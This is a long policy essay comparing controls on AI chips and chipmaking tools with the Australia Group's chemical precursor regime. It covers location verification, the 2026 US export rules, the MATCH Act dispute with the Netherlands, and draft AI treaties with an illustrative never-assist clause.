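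A few days earlier, for example, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had said that servers with advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Because Gigabyte could identify the customer, investigators have a place to start, which they might never have with an unlabelled liquid. But the record helped only after the servers had been diverted.

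### What a chip can prove about itself

Supplier controls on Iraq worked better when UN inspectors could check goods after delivery. The Australia Group has no inspectors, and a drum of precursor chemicals can't transmit its own location. If AI chips could do so reliably, governments would have a cheap way to check them after delivery, which precursor controls lack.

The most developed method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to a chip, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it within four milliseconds. The signal has travelled both ways, so the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, more than 3,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 23 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't establish that the chip is far away, because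 a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. To fake a fast answer from Malaysia, a smuggler would need to extract the chip's key and leave a machine there to use it.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to a study that Ansari cites, setting it up and maintaining it with several dozen servers around the world would cost under a million dollars over several years. That is very little compared with the price of the chips.

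The industry has been less positive in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location requirements in a proposed US law new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the proposal, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly meet them. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Since he wants the law passed, his account is weaker evidence than the demonstrations.

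Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 of the company's chips. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool to verify which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that the tool does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. An honest data centre can use it to show that its chips are in place, but smugglers presumably won't install it.

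The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory, though Infobae reports that companies could also satisfy it with site inspections or sworn statements. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. Officials could learn from a location check that a chip had left Malaysia, but not what it had been used for there or who had rented it.

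Technology for checking a chip's work is much less advanced. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were generally the least ready:

- **Counting operations.** The H100 has internal counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's built-in software. Engineers have not built a working version that resists tampering.
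- **Proving what a training run did.** A developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector would repeat parts of the run to see whether one copy really led to the next. Researchers have yet to develop a secure and efficient version for large runs.
- **Switching a chip off.** One design spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, which disable it unless it regularly receives a new authorisation. Nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack.

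Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough chips. Work begun in 2026 would then finish between about 2031 and 2034, close to when he thinks the leverage over manufacturing could start to disappear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also treats on-chip checks of location and type of work as a subject for research.

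The owner of a chip can also take their time tampering with it. A company that wants to avoid paperwork would mostly try to alter the software, which existing protections can make difficult. A government laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, but could not realistically do this to thousands. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough if tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find later. That standard is reasonable where inspectors have access, but it would not help much with a smuggler whose data centre nobody can visit.

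Importing countries would probably accept a location check more readily than a kill switch. A foreign government that could disable a country's chips would have power over its hospitals, banks and research as well as its dangerous AI projects. Even the US Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

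### Dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology

Many critics of this kind of control argue against the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three objections. First, AI is useful in almost every part of the economy, while the most politically important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, AI becomes more valuable gradually, while even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position.

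These objections are weaker against the comparison with chemicals. The civilian chemical industry is also vast, yet governments license part of its trade. They can ask why a printing company wants ten times its usual amount of solvent without restricting the whole industry. Thiodiglycol is easier to obtain than plutonium, and probably easier to obtain than a large number of advanced chips, so an imperfect control on chips could still be tighter than the Australia Group's.

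Chemical arsenals also become more useful as they grow. An army with 1,000 tonnes of mustard gas can do more than one with 100, so a control that halves its supply is useful. If AI is similar, causing a chip shortage could be worthwhile even if it never stops a project altogether. But the critics are right that controls do more harm when a technology has many uses, because each mistaken refusal may hold up useful work.

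Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful and harmful uses of AI can't be separated the way they can in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can look for those activities. The same AI system, however, might help a scientist discover a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve toxin. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, but think it will be nearly impossible to prevent misuse once somebody has built a model.

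*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because it governs ingredients and factories with both civilian and military uses. The paper acknowledges that the weapons themselves are not dual-use in this way. Officials who license thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, know what they are trying to prevent, and almost nobody has a legitimate need for tonnes of mustard gas. Chip licensing has no such clear target, because chips are ordinary inputs to AI systems that are usually ordinary products too.

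Chlorine is a closer comparison to AI chips, because the weapon and the ordinary product are the same substance. The general purpose criterion makes a chlorine attack illegal, but suppliers can do little to prevent one, since almost any town may have a good reason to keep chlorine.

The size of a chip order gives officials some help in judging it. A small weather office that orders 10,000 H100s should have to explain why it needs them, and a customer with ten can't quickly train a very large model from scratch. But a company that runs a popular AI service may need 10,000 chips to answer its users' questions, and it could later use the same chips to train a new model. To judge that order, officials would have to ask what the company plans to train, how it will test the result and whether it will publish the weights. A Belgian official who licenses solvent has fewer questions and can answer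 most of them by visiting the printing works.

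## Current controls on AI chips measured against the Australia Group's rules

No group of governments does for AI chips what the Australia Group does for precursors. Most of the controls in force in late 2026 are American, and the United States applies many of them to goods that foreign companies make and sell. The American controls are stricter than the Australia Group's rules in some respects, especially in what they require after delivery, but other supplier countries have adopted only parts of them.

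| Feature of the Australia Group | Nearest equivalent for AI chips and chipmaking tools | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty ban on the activity behind the controls | None | Nobody |
| A common list | A US list that also covers foreign-made chips; shorter Dutch and Japanese lists of tools | The United States, and some allies in part |
| Common licensing factors | US factors only | The United States |
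| A catch-all control | Broad US controls on how buyers use the goods; allies' controls mostly cover weapons and military uses | The United States, and allies more narrowly |
| Consultation after a denial | No known rule, only diplomacy case by case | The United States and individual allies |

### An American list and its partial copies

The Australia Group's members agree on their control lists together, whereas the United States drew up its list of AI chips alone in October 2022. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also apply to chips made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that a December 2024 version of the rule treats effectively every chip in the world as American when it is part of a chipmaking tool. The result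 is close to a common list for AI chips, but one government decides what is on it.

The United States has less control over chipmaking tools and depends more on its allies' own laws, because Dutch and Japanese firms build some of the most important tools. Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state control goods that are on no common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands cited this article in June 2023 when it began to require licences for more chipmaking tools. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to control 23 types of tool. CSIS concludes that the allies it studied could all list advanced AI chips as well, so a lack of legal power does not fully explain why their controls are weaker.

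US allies mostly lack the powers that make an export control list hard to evade. None has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and EU countries have to use sanctions law to restrict a named foreign company. After Japan tightened its controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms lawfully moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

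Slow coordination has also helped buyers. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July, and the Netherlands did not until September. In June and July of that year, China imported $5 billion of these tools, mostly from those two countries, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, would be the obvious place to agree a common list. Its members, which include Russia, add items only by consensus, usually once a year. CSIS considers agreement with Russia unfeasible on anything with geopolitical implications, and reports that a new item can take up to three years to list even in favourable conditions. The founding document also says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group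 of states". Some members have started to coordinate informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

The Australia Group also needs consensus, but Russia is not a member and so cannot block its decisions. Russia had no vote, for example, when the Group listed the Novichok precursors. Leaving Russia out would not guarantee agreement on chips, because in a chip group with the same rules, the Netherlands could veto a new entry.

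### Licences for five more countries

In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued a 132-page interim final rule that took effect on the 19th. An interim final rule lets the department skip the usual public consultation beforehand (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule's purpose, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

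One part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, mainly through smuggling to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but this requirement is missing from other law firms' summaries.

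Suppose a Malaysian data centre company orders 2,000 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists three things BIS will consider: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well Malaysia's export controls work, and how closely Malaysia cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The second is also one of the Australia Group's eight factors. The others concern American interests and relations with an American agency, so a Dutch or Japanese official could not simply adopt them. The list does not include whether the order suits the buyer's business, which is the first thing a Belgian official would ask about a printer's solvent. BIS can presumably ask about it anyway.

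The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier reports its shipments every month. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. There is a reasonable case for this, since the US government can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But the Australia Group bases its faster procedure on a country's non-proliferation record, and importing countries already suspect it of protecting its members' industries. They would have better grounds to suspect the United States of the same, because its exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters.

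Unlike the Australia Group, the United States also threatens other countries with penalties. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers.

### Data centres and rented chips

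The rule's other main part covers rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to any data centre abroad that gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of compute. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries on an American list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

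The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

If the Malaysian company gets its 2,000 chips and rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer, it stays below the threshold. At 40 per cent of top speed, 750 chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months. The rule makes it hard for Chinese companies to rent enough chips to train the very largest models, but not smaller ones.

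BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that operate as a single pooled resource, so splitting the work between them does not help. It is less clear whether anyone would notice if a developer rented 700 chips from each of two unrelated companies.

If the Malaysian company later rented the same Chinese developer 1,000 chips, it would need a licence for hardware it already owns, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. A data centre already above the threshold when the rule came in has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to keep serving these customers. The Australia Group's Guidelines place no comparable requirement on a printer who has already received his solvent.

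Suppliers also have to find out more about their customers. Under US export rules, a supplier "knows" about a use if it is aware that the use is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the law firm Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, while Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign to resolve. On either reading, a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions, whereas an exporter still could under the Australia Group's catch-all.

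This control covers only chips and equipment already on the US list, however, so it does not replace a catch-all. The United States has had a separate control for unlisted goods since October 2022, which can require a licence for almost anything that would help China make advanced chips. Allies' catch-alls generally cover only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, though the EU's may reach further. A Dutch official who learned that an unlisted pump was going to a Chinese chip factory might therefore have no catch-all power to stop it.

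The November rule has one exception based on use. It exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention permits every peaceful use of a toxic chemical, provided the quantity is consistent with that use.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

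### Undercutting and the MATCH Act

American toolmakers' main complaint is that foreign competitors can sell to customers whom American companies have to refuse. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official in charge of US export controls, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that even after the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to impose controls, companies in those countries would be able to sell China goods and services that their American rivals could not. US officials generally presume they will refuse a licence for controlled sales to China, whereas Japanese officials reportedly do not.

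Under the Australia Group's no-undercut policy, if the United States denied an export, other members would only have to consult it before selling to the same buyer. The MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies much less choice.

Under the Senate version, American officials would first negotiate with allies for controls comparable to their own. They would have 150 days after the bill became law, extendable by up to 90. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American restrictions to an ally's companies if the ally had still not matched the US controls, diplomacy was exhausted, and further delay would materially harm US security. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the restrictions would cover immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than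 the ones ASML already cannot sell to China. A House version allowed 240 days, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X, a newsletter that opposes the bill.

The bill also covers repairs, software updates and other services for machines at certain Chinese factories, and this may be its most effective part. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough of ASML's machines for three years of expansion, but that their output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without maintenance. A machine is bought once, like Libya's factory at Rabta, but it keeps needing service, so officials get repeated chances to refuse. The original bill would have had officials normally deny licences for this work. Eastland reports that Congress has softened this, so companies would need US permission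 to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so.

In the two-supplier game, the MATCH Act would be a very large penalty for undercutting. But the game assumes that both governments agree about the danger, and the American and Dutch governments do not fully agree. Consultation gives the government that first refused the export a chance to explain its reasons. A deadline can change what ASML sells without changing what Dutch officials believe, and officials who remain unconvinced may put little effort into enforcing the rule.

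An earlier case suggests that consultation between governments can stop a sale. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship one of its most advanced machines to China, and US rules could not prevent it. According to Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the Dutch licence lapsed and the machine was never shipped. Denial notices are supposed to work in a similar way, by sharing information, but in this case the United States was also applying pressure.

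### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government spent much of November 2026 trying to stop the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country was responsible for its own export controls and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. The next day, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). He said the bill might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

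The Netherlands has a commercial interest, since China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025 and should provide about 20 per cent in 2026. ASML's finance chief argues that new restrictions would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. He has a financial reason to say so, but Iraq's experience with precursors gives the argument some support.

Besides their commercial objection, the Dutch say they prefer to decide case by case and cooperate voluntarily, which is roughly how the Australia Group works. They already license some of these machines. Germany has also objected to the bill.

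### The three bills in December 2026

By early December the MATCH Act and two other chip bills were close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to add all three to the annual defence bill, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. As of November, President Trump had not endorsed the three bills, although his officials had given Congress technical advice on the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

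The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, the best chip the Trump administration has allowed Chinese customers to buy, with sales approved case by case. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres. If these become law, they might remove some of the doubt about BIS's authority over remote access.

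The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for exported chips. These checks could help allies as well as the United States, and the Australia Group has no counterpart to them.

### Controlling the model instead of the chip

Most of these rules control inputs, but in June 2026 a US government directive required licences for two AI models made by Anthropic, an American developer. Licensing a finished model is more like controlling a toxic chemical than controlling its precursors. Officials can test what a model does, whereas they have to guess what a buyer will do with chips. But licensing works only while the developer keeps control of the model, since a copy of its weights can cross a border without any shipment.

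The US government has not applied this approach consistently. The November rule formally rescinded an unenforced 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers, including its control on exporting model weights. The new data centre control still covers some models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, it can apply when a data centre's non-Chinese customer trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

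### Rules against a rival and rules against a weapon

A Belgian official who refuses to license a precursor can cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the buyer's own government has usually joined. No treaty forbids a Chinese company to train an AI model, so American officials can justify refusing to license chip sales to it only on grounds of American security.

The security case is still serious. The Senate's MATCH bill describes advanced computing, including AI, as increasingly important to military power, and it names Huawei and two other Chinese companies that help develop advanced chips useful to the armed forces. Restricting only military buyers is also hard. For years the United States blocked chip sales to customers openly linked to the Chinese military while allowing sales to commercial ones, and shell companies helped the military evade the controls. CSIS gives this evasion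 as the reason for the China-wide rules of 2022. Officials who cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones have some reason to restrict the whole country.

Chemical controls also sometimes treat all buyers in a country alike, as the ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to Egypt does. But Egypt could end that ban by joining the Convention and accepting the same obligations as its other members. China has no comparable set of obligations it could accept in return for chips.

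In October 2022 the United States tried to connect chips to a banned activity. BIS told Americans that helping China make advanced chips "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction, and so required a licence. CSIS calls this judgment novel and notes that allies do not share it. A link this loose would justify controls on almost anything, because electricity and good universities can also help weapons designers, as advanced chips can.

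Critics can also quote Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, who said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Keeping a lead is a common foreign policy aim, but it differs from preventing an activity that everyone has given up. American companies train the largest models themselves. China could object, as many governments did to the export ban proposed in 1925, that restricting only supply favours the countries already ahead. Beijing has repeatedly accused US lawmakers of weaponising trade and technology.

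Some allies also see a double standard. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that Washington wanted to block European machines while some American firms could still sell AI chips to China. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling the H200 there, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily prevent sales of better chips. These steps would address part of his complaint, but they would not give the United States authority over Dutch exports.

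The Australia Group also began before there was a general ban on making chemical weapons, but its founders were responding to confirmed gas attacks that were already illegal. Governments could condemn those attacks whichever side they favored in the Iran-Iraq War. For chips, each ally has to decide how dangerous China's AI development is, and some in Europe regard Russia as the more urgent threat.

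## What a duty never to assist would say about AI

The never-assist clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention can be short because the rest of the treaty defines the activities that states must not help with. No treaty defines such activities for AI. If governments copied the clause unchanged into an AI agreement, a Dutch official deciding whether ASML may repair a machine abroad would not know which activities the Netherlands had agreed never to assist.

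Existing proposals suggest three candidates for the missing activity. A treaty could ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, the building of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically all mental tasks), or particular harmful uses of AI, such as attacks on power grids.

### Three activities a treaty could prohibit

A limit on training is the easiest to write down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI is an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses compute as a proxy.

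Even a numerical limit needs a careful definition of its unit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, set the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but defined a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train large models on shorter numbers, so read literally, the definition would exclude most of their operations. MIRI's draft counts operations in whatever format the chips use, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

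Inspectors could check this limit fairly well at large data centres. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. But 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, or in 12 days if they use faster 8-bit arithmetic, as MIRI assumes. Some clusters big enough to break the limit might therefore go undetected.

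Agreement is a harder problem, because leading developers would have to stop what they are doing. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes American and European rules that used compute thresholds to decide which models needed extra scrutiny, but a company that reports a run under such rules can still carry it out. MIRI concedes that the political will for a ban does not exist yet.

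A ban on superintelligence has to define something that nobody has built. MIRI defines it as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which an inspector could hardly test. Miotti defines it as an AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains, and a system might meet that definition without meeting MIRI's. To address this difficulty, MIRI would presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreement's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The Convention similarly treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose. In practice, though, officials applying MIRI's presumption would still have to rely on the FLOP limit.

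Governments might find this ban easier to accept because they would not have to give up an existing system. MIRI cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans a kind of weapon in advance and forbids states to transfer it to anyone. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the draft's authors, adds that a superintelligence nobody could control would destroy its owner too and so bring no strategic advantage. A government that believes this has little reason to cheat, but one that expects to stay in control has a strong reason to. Several AI companies name superintelligence as their goal.

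Bans on harmful uses would probably attract the most support. In MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the first step towards the full agreement is a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The full draft calls this a "No First Use" policy and applies it to power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and elections. That wording leaves states free to retaliate, as many states' reservations to the Geneva Protocol did, so a never-assist clause attached to it might allow a state to help an ally retaliate.

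Chip suppliers could do little to prevent such attacks, because the same chips could run a bank's customer service and an attacker might not need many of them. A new clause might also add nothing where a harmful use is already illegal. For example, a state that knowingly supplied computers for designing a nerve agent would already breach the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Prohibited activity | Clarity | Verification | Likely agreement | What a supplier could check before a sale |
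|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a FLOP limit | High, once states agree how to count | Good at large sites, poor at small ones | Low while leading developers exceed the limit | Whether the order would allow such a run, and what the buyer plans |
| Building superintelligence | Low without a presumption based on compute | Poor until it may be too late | Moderate on paper | Very little |
| Specified harmful uses | Fairly high for some uses | Mostly after the harm | Highest | Only warnings about the particular buyer |

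A FLOP limit is the most workable basis for a supplier duty, because a licensing official can compare an order with it. The limit will need frequent revision as training methods improve. Miotti proposes a yearly conference to review it, while MIRI would let the head of its treaty body change it immediately for thirty days, after which the states in charge would have to approve the change. Either process would be much faster than amending the Convention's schedules. But a chip supplier could then sign a lawful contract and have it become prohibited assistance before the chips are delivered.

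### What the existing drafts forbid suppliers to do

Miotti's draft treaty draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear treaty but leaves out the never-assist clause. It bans the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above its limit, where "transfer" means handing over a finished system. No article plainly forbids a party from selling 100,000 chips to a country outside the treaty, even if the party knows that the buyer means to exceed the limit. The draft does require parties to report where they hold large concentrations of advanced hardware.

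States that accepted Miotti's limit would get a promise of good-faith cooperation to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world, so a country could hope to share in those benefits without joining.

By contrast, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is almost entirely about supply. Its model is the rule on nuclear exports in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that a new international AI agency had found compliant with its safety and security standards. An official would only have to check whether the agency had found the buyer's country compliant. Belfield also wants a chip register under which the last recorded holder would be responsible for any chip that goes missing.

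The reward for compliance is access to chips. Belfield thinks this would work because chips soon fall behind newer ones, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. Exporters would also want to deny chips to "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated. But the plan leaves the agency's standards to define which training runs are too risky to permit, so an exporter would know whom it may supply before states had agreed which training runs to prevent.

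Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent it as another unequal treaty. He says it would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the American controls do not. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. China might then find the offer unattractive, because it would have to satisfy a body in which it had no vote.

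MIRI's draft contains the most detailed rules. Its Article I follows the nuclear treaty, but MIRI does not think it is enough for states not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to build superintelligence. Parties would also have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop countries outside the agreement from building it. The "or" means a party could meet this duty by not interfering. MIRI confirms that Article I does not oblige anyone to enforce the ban on outsiders.

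The chip rules are in other articles. Parties would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within a country. The treaty body would normally approve chip sales between parties and normally refuse sales to anyone else. Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw. Selling them, even between parties, would require the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

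The agreement has its own never-assist clause in Article VIII. Parties must not assist, encourage or share banned research, and the listed forms of assistance include funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and providing chips. In MIRI's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three countries would be responsible. The clause covers banned research but does not mention training runs above the limit. A party that lent engineers to an oversized run abroad would have to be held in breach of Article I, for engaging in activity that "materially" advances towards superintelligence.

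In return, parties could keep their AI chips and run existing models under supervision. Some countries may find the conditions strict. A Brazilian laboratory planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A country that withdrew would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters during its 12-month notice period. Developing countries have objected under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Australia Group's controls, which are much less restrictive.

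The draft also lists remote deactivation among the possible checks, which would let the Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. *Article VII*, an online version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, does not mention remote deactivation, though it too requires owners to switch off hardware that inspectors cannot verify.

### An illustrative clause

None of these drafts applies the chemical clause directly to large training runs. The wording below illustrates how a draft could do so in a treaty that also bans runs above a FLOP limit for every party, including the suppliers.

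An illustrative clause could read: "(1) Each State Party undertakes never to assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to carry out a training run that this treaty prohibits States Parties from carrying out. (2) Assistance includes selling, renting out or servicing AI chips or the equipment to make them, providing money, staff or unpublished training methods, and permitting a supplier to do any of these. (3) A State Party breaches this undertaking if, when it gives assistance, it knows that the assistance will probably contribute to such a run, or deliberately avoids finding out. (4) Each State Party shall require its nationals and companies, wherever they act, to identify the ultimate user, to check that the computing power fits the stated purpose, and to stop all assistance once they learn of a prohibited run. A supplier that meets these requirements is not liable for what the user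 does."

Paragraph 1 uses the Convention's phrase "prohibited to a State Party" so that it covers help to countries outside the treaty. Paragraph 2 makes clear that a licence can be assistance, which the Convention leaves open. Paragraph 3 makes the most natural reading of the chemical clause explicit.

Paragraph 4 covers carelessness. A government that never required its companies to identify their customers would breach it, even if the government knew nothing about any particular run. The paragraph also closes the Convention's gap on companies acting abroad. Its last sentence is a safe harbour that protects ordinary trade. Without that protection, a company that had asked all the right questions might still refuse a Malaysian hospital's order for fear of what the hospital's successors would do.

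### Five cases

The United States licenses the sale of 2,000 H100s to a Brazilian laboratory, which says it will use them to run existing models for hospitals. A year later, the laboratory breaks the limit by using them for a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about six weeks. The United States has not breached the clause, because it did not know this would happen and had no reason to suspect it.

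It would make no sense to infer knowledge from the size of the order alone, because any customer with 2,000 chips, like this laboratory, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. Once the run comes to light, American suppliers must stop repairs and software updates, but the laboratory still has the chips and can probably repeat the run several times before it needs help.

Suppose a developer opens ten accounts with a cloud company and rents 120 H100s through each. In a month, the developer uses each account to perform about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well below the limit, but the combined total exceeds it. If all ten accounts are used to adjust the same model, this is one training run under MIRI's definition, which covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters.

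The cloud company would have to identify the ultimate user, and ten accounts with one payer should be easy to connect. If it had arranged its billing to avoid noticing this, it would lose the safe harbour. A government that knew about the arrangement and let it continue would be in breach. The clause would work less well if the developer used ten cloud companies in ten countries, because each could check its own customer honestly and find nothing wrong.

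**Repairs to a chipmaking machine.** A Dutch engineer repairs a lithography machine at a factory abroad. The factory makes chips for phones and cars, and also for a laboratory that has announced a run above the limit. The repair contributes to the run only through the chips, but "in any way" is broad enough to include indirect help.

The case is difficult because it depends on how much of the factory's output goes to the laboratory. If the laboratory takes most of the chips, the Netherlands knows that the repair will probably contribute. If it takes one chip in a thousand, a ban on repairs would mostly hurt phone buyers, and the Dutch could reasonably start by asking the factory to stop supplying the laboratory. MIRI's rules on chipmaking equipment cover sales and transfers but do not mention repairs, while the American MATCH Act does cover them.

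**Publication of a training method.** A researcher publishes a method that cuts the compute needed to train a given model to a tenth. Paragraph 2 covers only unpublished methods, so the clause does not apply. If she had taught the method privately to a laboratory she knew was planning a prohibited run, her government would have had to stop her once it learned what she was doing.

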